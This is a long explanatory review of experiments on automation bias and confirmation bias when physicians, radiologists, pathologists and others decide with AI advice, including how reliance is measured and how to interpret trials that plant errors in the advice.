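# Automation bias and confirmation bias when people decide with AI advice: the experiments and what they show

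## The two biases and how an experiment can detect them

Automation bias is the tendency to favour an automated system's output over contrary evidence or one's own correct judgment. A doctor who gives up a correct diagnosis because an artificial intelligence (AI) system proposes another may be showing this bias. Confirmation bias is the tendency to seek, accept or overweight information because it fits what one already believes. A doctor who has a wrong diagnosis in mind, sees the AI propose the same one and stops looking may be showing it.

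In both cases, the AI recommends an answer, sometimes with evidence or an explanation, and a person makes the final decision. Romeo and Conti (2025) point out in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* that European rules such as the AI Act stress human oversight of such systems but don't adequately address the chance that the overseer will simply defer to them.

### Where the two ideas came from

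The idea of automation bias comes from aviation research in the 1990s, when computers were taking over navigation and fault detection in the cockpit. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had pilots of these computerised aircraft fly test scenarios. They described the bias as using the computer's prompts as a shortcut instead of carefully gathering and weighing information. It leads to errors of commission, in which people act on a wrong directive without checking it or despite instruments that contradict it. It also leads to errors of omission, in which people miss a problem because the system did not flag it.

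Skitka's final report to NASA on this work, *Automation*, describes an experiment that measured both. Eighty students flew eight simulated flights each, steering with a joystick while they watched a map and a set of gauges for 100 events that called for a button press. Half of them had an aid that announced events and told them what to press. The experimenters made the aid miss six events and give a wrong directive at six others, and they warned its users that the aid could err but the gauges never did. On average, students with the aid overlooked 2.44 of the six unannounced events, while students without it overlooked 0.18. Those with the aid also followed 3.92 of the six wrong directives. Despite this strong automation bias, they did better overall, with 88.67 correct responses out of 100 against 83.68, because the aid helped so much on the other 88 events.

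The idea of confirmation bias is older than that of automation bias. Francis Bacon complained in 1620 that once people hold an opinion, they make everything else fit it. In 1960, the psychologist Peter Wason studied the idea experimentally by asking people to discover a rule about numbers, and they mostly tested examples that fitted their guess. Nickerson (1998) reviewed the later research in *Confirmation Bias*. He used the term to mean that people seek, interpret and weigh evidence in a partial way, mostly without realising it, and he stressed that they do this even when they have no stake in the answer.

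Nickerson points out that an observation supports a belief only to the extent that it is more likely if the belief is true than if it is false, and that people tend to consider only the case where the belief is true. If an AI answers "yes" in nearly every case, its "yes" gives almost no support to someone who already thinks the answer is yes, though the match can still feel like support. *What's the Difference?* (2026), on people who diagnose themselves with AI, describes the expected pattern, in which a recommendation that matches the user's first idea makes the user surer of it, and the user may discount one that contradicts it.

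### Four combinations of judgment and advice

Suppose a person judges a yes-or-no case, sees the AI's recommendation, and then makes a final decision. The first judgment and the advice can each be right or wrong.

| First judgment | Advice | If the final decision is wrong | What the combination can reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | The person gave up a correct judgment | Automation bias |
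| Wrong | Right | The person kept a mistake against good advice | Confirmation bias, or plain distrust of the AI |
| Wrong | Wrong | The advice left a mistake in place | Confirmation bias, if confidence or checking is also on record |
| Right | Right | The person left a correct answer that the AI shared | Neither bias; usually a slip |

A negative consultation occurs when someone's first judgment is correct but they change it to a wrong one after wrong advice. According to *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a 2012 review by Goddard and colleagues proposed measuring automation bias by counting negative consultations, because the count excludes mistakes people would have made anyway. A single negative consultation is weak evidence of bias, since someone who was unsure of their correct answer may sensibly defer to a system that is usually right. The case for bias is stronger when people could plainly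 see contrary evidence, as Skitka's students could, or when they switch more often than the system's accuracy justifies.

When the person is wrong and the AI is right, a refusal to switch could come from confirmation bias or from a general dislike of algorithms. Someone who dislikes algorithms in general would also resist advice that agrees with them. To separate the two explanations, an experimenter has to compare how people treat congruent advice (advice that matches the judgment they had already formed) with how they treat contrary advice of the same quality.

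That comparison needs a benchmark, because some gain in confidence from agreement is rational. Suppose a person is right 70% of the time and an AI is right 80% of the time, with independent mistakes. They are right in about 90% of the cases where they agree, and the AI is right in about 63% of the cases where they disagree. The person can therefore reasonably become much surer after agreement and often switch after disagreement. Bias means relying on the advice more than its accuracy justifies, or resisting good advice more than its accuracy justifies.

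Results are hardest to interpret when the person's first decision and the AI's advice are both wrong. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) points out that nobody can infer reliance when the first decision already matches the advice, because the answer stays the same whether or not the person considered the advice. Experimenters therefore also record confidence, time spent, or whether people open further evidence. Adding another adviser can help too. The question-answering teams in *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) missed only 3.9% of their chances to gain from correct AI advice, but the figure rose to 64.5% when one AI backed a team's wrong answer. That increase reflects both bias and a reasonable preference for an answer supported two to one.

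Agreement between a person and an AI does not by itself prove either bias. If each is right in 80 of 100 yes-or-no cases and their mistakes are independent, they will agree in 68 cases even though neither has seen the other's answer. *Under what influence*, by Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues, examined four diagnostic studies with 330 practitioners and more than 15,000 decisions. Agreement with the AI reached 81%, but the AI's influence on decisions varied widely. It was greatest for X-rays, while readers of magnetic resonance (MRI) scans showed a marked tendency to keep their first view.

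### Counting reliance, with one worked example

Over-reliance is the share of wrong AI advice that people follow, and under-reliance is the share of correct AI advice that they reject. Appropriate reliance means following correct advice and rejecting wrong advice.

Imagine 100 yes-or-no cases in which the AI is right in 80. People follow 76 of the 80 right answers and 12 of the 20 wrong ones. They get 84 cases right, 76 by following the AI and 8 by rejecting its advice. Then a designer introduces a new interface that makes people more careful.

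| | Old interface | New interface |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers that people follow, of 80 | 76 | 68 |
| Wrong answers that people follow, of 20 | 12 | 6 |
| Under-reliance | 5% | 15% |
| Over-reliance | 60% | 30% |
| Correct decisions, of 100 | 84 | 82 |

The new interface halves over-reliance but makes decisions slightly worse overall, because it prevents six errors but causes eight new ones. Reporting only over-reliance would make the interface look like a success.

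If *a* is the share of cases in which the AI is right, *U* is under-reliance and *O* is over-reliance, then the share of correct decisions is *a*(1 − *U*) + (1 − *a*)(1 − *O*). When the AI is right 80% of the time, one point of under-reliance reduces correct decisions as much as four points of over-reliance. If the AI were right only 60% of the time, the same two interfaces would give 73 and 79 correct decisions out of 100, and the new one would do better. Which interface is better therefore depends on the AI's accuracy. It also depends on how serious each kind of error is. If wrongly following the AI means a missed cancer and wrongly ignoring it means a repeat scan, the new interface may be better even at 80% accuracy, where it gives 82 correct decisions and the old one gives 84.

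People in the example also became better at telling right advice from wrong, since the gap between how often they followed each grew from 35 to 55 percentage points. They did worse overall because they also became warier of all advice. Signal detection measures separate these two changes.

Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, tested a real interface and found a shift in the opposite direction, toward accepting more advice. Their 240 participants judged used-car prices with an AI that combined an assessment based on a photo with one based on the car's specifications. Some participants also saw the two assessments separately. When the assessments agreed, these participants followed the combined advice more, even though the experimenters had chosen cases so that the AI was right 75% of the time whether or not the assessments agreed. When the assessments conflicted,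 seeing the conflict had no effect. Participants therefore accepted more advice without getting better at spotting bad advice. Mishra and colleagues note that accuracy alone cannot reveal this, because the same gain in accuracy can come from accepting more good advice or from better telling good advice from bad. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) argues similarly that a skill test measuring how well people catch AI errors must also measure how well they leave correct output alone.

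Researchers use different denominators to measure over-reliance, which can change the result greatly. Suppose people receive wrong advice in 20 cases and give the AI's wrong answer in 12, but in 9 of those 12 they had already chosen that answer themselves. Only 3 are changes of mind, out of the 11 cases in which people started out right. Over-reliance is 60% if all 20 cases count and 27% if only those 11 do. *AI, Take the Wheel* uses the narrower measure and reports that teams were misled in 1.7% of the cases in which they were first correct. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments. Ten measured only whether the final decision followed right or wrong advice, ten also took the first judgment into account, and two used a scheme built around the AI's dominance over the user. For numerical estimates, researchers also use the weight of advice,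 which is how far a person moves towards the AI's number as a share of the distance between that number and their first estimate.

### What each design choice lets one conclude

What an experimenter can observe depends on when the advice appears. If people record a first judgment before seeing the advice, the experimenter can see every change of mind, and 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed work this way at least in part. This design is less realistic, because in many workplaces the recommendation is on the screen from the start, and committing to an answer first may make people think harder or cling to what they wrote. If the advice appears immediately, the experimenter has to estimate its influence by comparison with people who did not receive it. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) describes one way to do this, which takes the share of unaided participants who disagree with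 the AI on a case and calculates by what fraction that share is lower in the advised group. This gives a rate for each case but cannot identify the individuals who changed their minds.

A control group without AI shows what people would have done on their own. Skitka needed one to show both that the aid caused the missed events and that it was worth having. Other controls test for narrower effects. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), people from the US Military Academy and members of the public made a first identification in each of ten scenarios. They then received an accurate or inaccurate recommendation from either an AI or a human analyst. People also follow bad advice from other people, so only the difference between the two sources is due to automation. In the control scenarios, participants received no recommendation and had no chance to revise their answer. The design therefore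 cannot show how many would have changed it just because they were asked again.

Experimenters can give the AI to one group and withhold it from another, or test the same people with and without it. Using separate groups avoids carry-over between conditions, but the groups need to be large because people differ a great deal in skill. Testing the same people twice removes those differences but allows memory, practice and fatigue to affect the results. People also change as they use a system, a subtler problem that Wang and Baiocchi (2026) analyse in detail in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*. They may come to trust the system more, tire of its alerts, or learn where it fails. If the experiment randomises case by case whether the AI appears, many of the "unaided" decisions come from people whom the AI has already influenced, and the comparison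 can mislead. Giving each person the AI throughout or not at all yields a sound estimate of the overall effect, but cannot separate the effect of first using the AI from the effect of growing used to it. Wang and Baiocchi propose staggering the times at which people gain and lose the AI, so that a trial can also measure how they change after losing it. Only 51 of the 274 randomised trials in their review dealt with such changes at all.

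Experimenters can plant errors in the AI's advice or use errors that a real AI made. Planting errors lets them set the number and make sure that a careful person could catch them. The results of such experiments show what people do when they meet an error, but not how much harm to expect in practice, because the experimenters chose the error rate. Skitka's aid failed on 12 events in 100. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, Sánchez (2026) discusses a mammography experiment in which a simulated AI was wrong in 12 of 40 cases, and warns against applying the experiment's figures directly to the clinic. Real errors have a realistic frequency and character, but they may cluster in hard cases where people would have gone wrong alone, which makes it difficult to attribute people's mistakes to the advice.

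All of the reliance measures require a known right answer. When there isn't one, as with a political essay or an open question in data analysis, an experimenter can still randomly assign the direction of the advice and see whether people's conclusions shift with it. Such a shift shows that the advice influenced people, but not that it made their conclusions worse. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) mentions an experiment of this sort, in which a chatbot's help with writing shifted the opinions in the text, and the writers' own opinions, towards those the model suggested.

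### How reviews summarise the evidence

Bengio and colleagues conclude that automation bias persists with new AI tools and that evidence of it in work with generative AI has accumulated. Its size and persistence appear to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are for their decisions. They cite a randomised experiment with 2,784 participants, who corrected fewer of an AI's mistakes when correcting them took extra effort or when they already thought well of AI.

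Romeo and Conti reviewed 35 studies with 19,774 participants. They found that explanations may make a system more acceptable but are often not enough to improve accuracy or reduce automation bias, and they see more promise in getting people to verify the advice themselves. Because they selected studies that focused on automation bias or over-reliance, their review is a poor guide to how often people make the opposite mistake of rejecting good advice. Raees and Papangelis reviewed a smaller set of 22 studies that covers both mistakes. Interventions improved reliance in seven studies, had a negative effect in five and had no clear effect in six. Twenty of the 22 studies relied on lay participants or crowd workers, and seven used a simulated AI.

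A meta-analysis of 106 experiments, which Mishra and colleagues cite, found that people and AI together did worse on average than the better of the two alone. Results are better for some medical tasks. Sánchez reports that AI support raised cancer detection from 5.0 to 6.4 per 1,000 women in a large Swedish screening trial, whereas the evidence that relying on AI harms clinicians' performance comes from single studies or weaker designs. He chose his sources alone and by judgment, so the balance of evidence he presents partly reflects his own choices. In the one randomised trial of open-ended diagnosis that he found, physicians with access to GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, scored 76% and physicians without it scored 74%. The model alone scored 92%, so the physicians' results look more like under-reliance than over-reliance.

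## Physicians given chatbot advice with planted errors

In the summer of 2025, a team led by Ihsan Ayyub Qazi at Lahore University of Management Sciences (LUMS) in Pakistan asked 44 physicians to diagnose six written cases. The physicians could read advice on each case from GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. Half of them got the model's original advice. The other half got advice in which the team had planted errors on three of the six cases. All 44 had completed a 20-hour course on what such models can do, how to prompt them and how to judge their output, so they knew the advice could be wrong.

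In the trial reported in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, the physicians had 75 minutes, could use conventional reference sources and could choose whether to consult the AI's advice. About 70% of participants in both groups consulted it, according to NEJM Clinician. The trial's registration, Lahore University of Management Sciences' *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*, describes the errors as subtle but clinically significant, and as mistakes that trained doctors should be able to identify.

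### Scoring and results

For each case, the physicians named three possible diagnoses, gave findings for and against each, chose the most likely one and proposed up to three next steps. Three other physicians graded the answers without knowing which group they came from.

The score depends mainly on whether a physician reached the right final diagnosis, and much less on the reasoning behind it. Under the registered scheme, the most accurate diagnosis earns 18 points and a reasonable alternative earns 9, while a plausible entry on the list, a correct finding or a good next step each earns at most 1. If a physician gives one finding for and one against each diagnosis, the maximum is 30 points, 60% of which come from the final diagnosis. Under the trial's other registration, Lahore University of Management Sciences' *Trust or Verify?* (2025), the final diagnosis earns only 2 points, less than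 a tenth of the total by the same count.

Physicians given error-free advice scored 84.9% on average, and those given advice with planted errors scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). On the final diagnosis alone, the scores were 90.5% and 76.1%, an adjusted difference of 18.3 points (10.0 to 26.6).

Only three of the six cases contained errors, so the effect on those cases was probably about twice as large, or about 28 points on the overall score. This assumes that the two groups did equally well on the other three cases. They may not have, because a physician who spots one mistake may also stop trusting good advice.

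Planting the errors let the researchers give one group correct advice and another group wrong advice on the same case, so the difficulty of the case can't explain the gap between the groups. Because the researchers chose the errors themselves, the result also depends less on the age of the model than most results about AI do. But three errors are a small sample, and more or less obvious ones might have misled many more physicians or hardly any.

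### What a group without AI would add

The team concluded that the wrong advice worsened diagnoses by inducing automation bias. The 14 points can't establish this, because the comparison group had correct advice. Suppose that a physician scores *C* on a case with correct advice, *N* with no advice and *W* with wrong advice. The trial estimates *C* − *W*, which has two parts:

*C* − *W* = (*C* − *N*) + (*N* − *W*)

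The first part is the help that physicians lost when the advice was no longer correct, and the second is the harm that the wrong advice did. A physician who spotted every planted error and solved those cases alone would score *N* on them. That physician would show no automation bias but would still score lower than the comparison group if correct advice is useful.

*The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, an earlier trial by the same team, measured how much GPT-4o helps and did include a group without AI. Among 58 physicians with similar training, those who could consult GPT-4o scored 71.4% and those with only conventional resources scored 42.6%, an adjusted difference of 27.5 points (22.8 to 32.2). Losing that much help on three of six cases would lower the average score by about 13.8 points, almost the entire 14.0-point gap in the trial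 with planted errors.

The conclusion reverses if correct advice helps very little. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), an American trial, found that physicians scored 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it. If correct advice adds only those 2 points, losing it on half of the cases would lower the average score by 1 point, and the other 13 points of the drop would be harm from the wrong advice.

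Neither estimate can safely be applied to the planted-error trial. Physicians with unaltered GPT-4o advice scored 84.9% in that trial and 71.4% in the team's earlier one, so the planted-error trial probably had easier cases or more lenient marking. Harm could therefore account for nearly all of the 14 points or almost none of them.

A third group, working on the same six cases without AI, would have settled this. It would also have shown whether physicians could reasonably have caught the errors. In the earlier trial, GPT-4o alone outscored the physicians who used it by 11.5 points, although LUMS reports that physicians did better than the model in 31% of cases. Those cases involved warning signs and context that the model seems to have missed. Deferring to a model with this record can be sensible, but the argument for bias would be much stronger if most unaided physicians had solved the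 three cases with planted errors.

Experiments that do have an unaided comparison suggest that wrong advice can cause harm. Teng, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration*, tested 111 medical students. According to *Reconciling how clinical reasoning is learned in the age of artificial intelligence*, the students answered 25 multiple-choice cases with no AI, reliable AI or flawed AI. Misleading explanations lowered their accuracy, while correct ones gave no significant improvement over having none. Most of the gap between the effects of right and wrong advice therefore seems to come from the harm done by wrong advice. But the students had less knowledge than practising physicians to help them resist a plausible explanation.

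*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites a simulated diagnostic study of 223 healthcare professionals in which correct AI advice greatly improved decisions and wrong advice pushed accuracy significantly below the baseline. Sánchez describes an eye-tracking study in which ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. When the AI missed a cancer, the readers' median detection rate was 39%, compared with 71% unaided. The study was small, and its designers deliberately included many AI errors.

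Part of this harm may have little to do with automation. In another experiment that Sánchez reviews, the same wrong advice reduced physicians' accuracy about as much whether they believed it came from an AI or a human expert. He also points out that the Pakistani trial had no untrained group. These physicians were not fully protected by their 20 hours of training, but the trial cannot show whether the training helped.

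### An earlier experiment with mammograms

Planted errors had already misled radiologists in 2023, in the experiment whose high error rate Sánchez warned against applying to the clinic. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to assess 50 mammograms using BI-RADS, a standard set of categories for breast imaging findings that helps doctors decide on next steps. The researchers chose a category to suggest for each image and presented it as an AI system's advice. The first ten suggestions were correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

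The table shows how often the radiologists chose the correct category. The figures for experience come from Diagnostic Imaging's *What a New Study Reveals About AI, Bias and Mammography Assessment*. The last column is calculated from the two before it.

| Readers | Average experience with mammograms | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong | Correct over all 40 images |
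|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 inexperienced | 5 months | 79.7% | 19.8% | 62% |
| 11 moderately experienced | 13 months | 81.3% | 24.8% | 64% |
| 5 very experienced | 130 months | 82.3% | 45.5% | 71% |

Experience made a large difference when the suggestion was wrong, but almost none when it was right. Even the very experienced readers misread more than half of the images that came with wrong suggestions. There were only five of these readers, so the size of their advantage is uncertain.

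Anyone who copied every suggestion would have been right on 28 of the 40 images, or 70%. The two less experienced groups did worse than that because they rejected about a fifth of the correct suggestions. They also accepted wrong ones, so they could not reliably tell when the system was right, which is a broader problem than excessive trust.

Dratsch and colleagues did not test the readers without AI, as Diagnostic Imaging notes, so, as in the Pakistan study, it is unclear how much the wrong suggestions lowered accuracy. If inexperienced readers would have got half of the difficult images right alone, the wrong suggestions lowered their accuracy by 30 percentage points, but if they would have got a quarter right, the drop was only 5 points.

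The ten correct suggestions at the start complicate the interpretation further, because they gave readers good reason to trust the system before it began to fail. Someone who starts with no idea of a system's accuracy and sees it succeed ten times out of ten can reasonably expect it to be right about 92% of the time (11/12, by Laplace's rule of succession). The inexperienced readers gave the system's accuracy a median rating of nine out of ten, and their own skill a two. Deferring was sensible given those beliefs, which were mistaken but which the experimenters had helped to create. Planted errors generally raise this difficulty. If people have learned that an adviser is reliable and the experimenters then make it unreliable without telling them, some of the measured over-reliance is a reasonable response to the adviser's earlier record.

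In *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), a press release from the Radiological Society of North America, Dratsch suggested safeguards such as showing users how confident the system is in each output, teaching them how it reasons, and making them feel accountable for their own decisions.

### Warnings that the AI can make mistakes

A simpler safeguard is the warning that many chatbots always display. Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026), in *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*, tested it with 186 fourth-year medical students. The students chose between two diagnoses in each of three cases, which the researchers had written so that both diagnoses fitted. They then read an explanation, supposedly from ChatGPT, of why the other diagnosis was correct, and could change their answer. Some also saw a prominent warning that ChatGPT can make mistakes and that they should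 check important information.

The students changed their diagnosis 15.3% of the time without the warning and 15.9% of the time with it. The odds ratio was 1.09, with a confidence interval from 0.46 to 2.59, so the data are compatible with a warning that roughly halves the odds of switching or more than doubles them. There was also little switching for the warning to prevent, since the students moved on average 15% of the way towards the advice, half of the 30% in an earlier meta-analysis of advice-taking. Kıyak and colleagues suggest that the students already found ChatGPT so lacking in credibility that a warning could hardly lower their opinion of it. Because both diagnoses fitted each case, a switch wasn't necessarily a mistake, so the experiment gives evidence about the influence of advice but not about whether a warning helps people to reject wrong advice.

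In *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024), Bo, Wan and Anderson had 400 participants answer logic questions from the American law school admission test and estimate quantities from images, both tasks with right answers. Under every piece of AI advice, one group saw a reminder to verify it and adapt it to the problem. Another group saw the words the model was uncertain about highlighted, and a third got advice that implied the answer without stating it.

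Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026) report in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* that each of these three changes reduced over-reliance in at least some settings. But in general none of them improved appropriate reliance, and in some conditions people became more confident after relying on the AI badly. Bo and colleagues add that a fixed notice may lose its effect once people have seen it many times.

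Blanchard and colleagues reviewed the wider research and found that general warnings had the weakest and most mixed effects of the measures they considered. In one experiment they describe, discrediting AI as a source made people more sceptical of AI in general but did not reduce the influence of the falsehoods they read. Describing where an AI tends to fail worked better, and helped people detect errors in three kinds of task. One likely reason is that a general warning applies equally to every answer, so it doesn't help people decide which ones to check.

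### Benchmark accuracy and a traffic light

The Lahore team tried a more specific signal in a follow-up trial (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*). They gave 72 AI-trained physicians six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1. This time, the advice contained planted errors in three cases for both groups. One group saw only the advice. The other also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests and, for each case, a numerical rating of the advice with a red, orange or green light.

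Physicians with the extra information scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). Unlike in the first trial, both groups had the same mixture of right and wrong advice, so a loss of correct advice can't explain the difference. The new interface probably improved the physicians' answers, although the lower end of the interval is close to zero.

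It is unclear whether the nudge reduced automation bias. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, the trial's registration by Lahore University of Management Sciences, explains how the light worked. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 itself rated their confidence in each recommendation, and the system averaged the ratings. The light was red if the average was below ChatGPT's benchmark accuracy, orange if it was above that but below 100%, and green only at 100%. A physician who saw a red light was therefore getting a second opinion from a panel that included two models from other companies.

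If the panel gave low ratings to the flawed recommendations, the light marked the cases physicians needed to reconsider. Physicians could then have scored higher by trusting the light as uncritically as the other group trusted the chatbot. To test this, an experimenter would have to make the light wrong in some cases, for example by showing green beside a planted error. Physicians who had become more critical would still catch some of those errors, while those who simply trusted the light instead of the chatbot would miss them. Adding a group that saw only the benchmark accuracy would show whether that figure helped by itself.

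A reliable second opinion is valuable to patients even if it leaves physicians as biased as before. But planted errors may make the panel look more reliable than it would be in practice. Because the researchers planted the errors, GPT-5.1 was rating claims that it might never have made itself. When a model makes its own mistake, it may well rate that mistake highly, and other models trained on similar material may share the mistake. The light could then stay orange or turn green on the errors that physicians would encounter in real use.

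The abstract of *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* gives one difference for all six cases, without separate results for correct and erroneous advice. The trial's registration included a plan to compare results by the colour of the light, which would partly fill this gap. Qazi and colleagues also intend to release the participants' data on publication, and other researchers could then calculate the two sets of results separately.

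The split matters because different patterns can produce the same average. A rise of 7.6 points could mean a gain of about 15 points on the cases with errors and no change on the others. It could also mean a gain of 20 points on the cases with errors and a loss of about 5 on those with sound advice, because the lights made physicians warier of all the advice. In the second pattern, the benefit depends on how common errors are. If one recommendation in ten were wrong, instead of one in two as in the trial, the same interface would lower the average score by about 2.5 points.

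## Pathologists who judged the same images with and without AI

Emely Rosbach's team, based mainly in Germany, asked 28 pathology experts to assess 20 tissue images without AI and, two weeks later, to assess the same images with an AI's estimate on the screen. This gave the researchers each expert's unaided judgments, which were missing from the studies of the Pakistani physicians and the radiologists who read mammograms. The AI made its own mistakes, so the researchers didn't need to plant any.

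The participants estimated what percentage of the cells in each image were tumour cells. *The estimation of tumor cell percentage for molecular testing by pathologists* explains that laboratories need this figure to interpret genetic tests, which can miss a mutation when a sample contains too few tumour cells. Pathologists usually judge it by eye because counting takes too long. Cells differ greatly in size, so the area that tumour cells cover can be a poor guide to their number. In *Automated tumor analysis for molecular profiling in lung cancer*, two experienced pathologists differed by more than 20 percentage points on 51 of 136 slides, including one where their estimates were 90% and 30%.

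Rosbach's team trained the AI on breast cancer images and tested it on a mixture of breast and bowel cancer. It detected cells very accurately in about half of the images and made substantial errors in the rest. Participants saw the AI's percentage, with one example of a cell it had classified as tumour and one it had classified as normal. They could also display coloured dots marking every cell it had detected. In each round, they judged half of the images against a ten-second countdown. The image blurred after three quarters of the time, but participants could still answer late. More than half of them had over 15 years of experience.

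Working alone, the pathologists missed the true percentage by an average of 13.6 points without the countdown and 15.3 points with it. With the AI, they missed by 11.7 and 12.2 points. The AI seems to have reduced the average error by about 2.4 points, though some of that improvement may come from practice, since everyone worked alone first.

Two papers look for biases behind this improvement. *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues, 2024) analyses the data for confirmation bias. *Stuck on Suggestions* (March 2026) analyses the same data for automation bias and for anchoring, in which a number seen earlier pulls the final judgment towards it.

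### Correct judgments that people gave up

Counting negative consultations requires answers that are either right or wrong, but an estimated percentage is usually only more or less accurate. *Stuck on Suggestions* therefore counts an estimate as correct if it falls on the same side of 25% tumour cells as the true value. Direct DNA sequencing requires at least 25%.

Suppose the true figure is 15% and a pathologist's first estimate is 20%. Two weeks later, the pathologist sees the AI's estimate of 40% and settles on 32%. The first estimate was on the correct side of the threshold, but the AI's estimate and the final one are on the wrong side, so this is a negative consultation. The laboratory would then run a test that could easily miss a mutation.

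In 67 of their 560 judgments with the AI, the participants moved from their original side of the threshold to the AI's side. This corrected a mistake in 29 cases and replaced a correct judgment with a wrong one in the other 38. *Stuck on Suggestions* reports an automation bias rate of about 7%, which is 38 divided by 560.

That figure is a share of all assisted judgments, but the error was possible only when the AI was wrong and the person had started out right. The paper doesn't give the number of judgments that met both conditions. If the AI was wrong on 5 of the 20 images, 140 judgments came with wrong advice. If people had started out right in 100 of those, they gave up a correct judgment 38% of the time. If the AI was wrong on ten images and people had started out right in 200 of the judgments with wrong advice, the rate would be 19%.

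*Stuck on Suggestions* notes that its 7% rate falls within the 6% to 11% that Goddard and colleagues found across other medical fields, and takes this as a sign that automation bias is fairly robust. This is a weak sign at best, because such a rate depends heavily on how often the system is wrong. People who follow almost all of a good system's rare errors can have the same rate as people who follow a few of a bad system's many errors.

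Pathologists' switches to the AI's side of the 25% cutoff did harm more often than good, even though their estimates became more accurate on average. This is possible because most estimates changed without crossing the cutoff, and because a move from 24% to 26% counts as one switch, just as a move from 20% to 80% does.

### How far people moved towards the AI

The weight of advice uses the whole estimate instead of one threshold. If *I* is the initial estimate, *A* the advice and *F* the final estimate, then

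weight of advice = (*F* − *I*) / (*A* − *I*)

The pathologist in the example started at 20 and ended at 32, moving 12 of the 20 points toward the AI's estimate of 40, so the weight is (32 − 20) / (40 − 20) = 0.6. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018) explains that a final estimate near the AI's does not show that the person took the advice. Someone who started at 33 and ended at 32 would finish just as close to the AI's 40, but would have moved slightly away from it, giving a weight of −0.14.

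The ratio becomes erratic when the advice is close to the first estimate. With a first estimate of 20 and advice of 21, a final estimate of 25 gives a weight of 5. Researchers often discard or trim such cases, and their choices affect the result. In a forecasting experiment, *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026), the weight on a personal AI's advice was 0.55 when the researchers estimated it by regression, but 0.41 when they calculated the ratio, left out cases with gaps of less than five units and limited the other values to between 0 and 1. For a human expert's advice, the weights were 0.55 and 0.44, so people gave the AI no more weight than the human expert.

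Rosbach's team used a variant that always lies between 0 and 1:

reliance score = |*F* − *I*| / (|*F* − *A*| + |*F* − *I*|)

In the example, the reliance score is 12 / (8 + 12), again 0.6. But the score counts any change as some reliance, even a move away from the AI. If the pathologist had moved away from the AI, from 20 to 16, the weight of advice would be −0.2, while the reliance score would be 4 / (24 + 4), or 0.14.

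The average reliance score was 0.51. The team also fitted a statistical model to predict each final estimate from the person's first estimate and the AI's. The coefficients were 0.55 for the person's own estimate and 0.44 for the AI's, which suggests people weighted the two nearly equally. *Stuck on Suggestions* concludes that the participants anchored on the AI.

A positive coefficient shows influence, which isn't necessarily bias. In the classic demonstrations of anchoring, an irrelevant number pulls people's judgments towards it. The AI's number was relevant, and it was closer to the truth than the person's first estimate in 297 judgments and further away in 234. Averaging two estimates is sensible when they are about equally good and their errors are independent. If the errors in each estimate have a standard deviation (a measure of typical spread) of 16 points, the errors in the average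 have a standard deviation of about 11.

*Stuck on Suggestions* cites research that treats a weight of about 50% as generally rational for independent advice. By that standard, the participants gave the AI's advice slightly too little weight. The paper stresses that they gave it more than the 30% typical of advice-taking experiments, but people who give advice only 30% weight usually gain less from it than they could.

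### What would have happened without the AI

The experiment had no second unaided round. People often give a different answer when they judge the same image again, and the measures above would count that change as an effect of the AI.

Such variation can be large. For *Evaluation of the proliferation marker Ki-67 in gliomas*, two pathologists twice estimated the percentage of dividing cells in 20 brain tumours, without AI. The second time, one pathologist put 7 of the tumours in a different category and the other put 12. The task and categories differed from those in Rosbach's experiment, so these figures can't be applied to it directly. But suppose that ordinary variation moves people across the 25% threshold in only one judgment in ten. If they had 200 chances to give up a correct judgment, about 20 of the 38 negative consultations would have occurred without advice.

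The coefficients have the same weakness. The table shows the values the measures would take for a hypothetical pathologist who ignores the AI completely and has a settled impression of each image. These impressions have a standard deviation of 25 points across images, and the AI's estimates scatter around them with a standard deviation of 15. Each reading also differs from the settled impression by a random amount. The calculation assumes that all of these quantities are independent and follow a bell curve.

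| Standard deviation of the random departure | Average reliance score | Coefficient of own first estimate | Coefficient of the AI's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 5 points | 0.36 | 0.87 | 0.10 |
| 10 points | 0.46 | 0.62 | 0.28 |
| 15 points | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| Rosbach's participants | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.44 |

The AI's coefficient is above zero because the pathologist's first estimate is an imperfect measure of how they usually judge the image. The AI's estimate also contains information about the image, so it helps predict the pathologist's second estimate even though the pathologist never used it.

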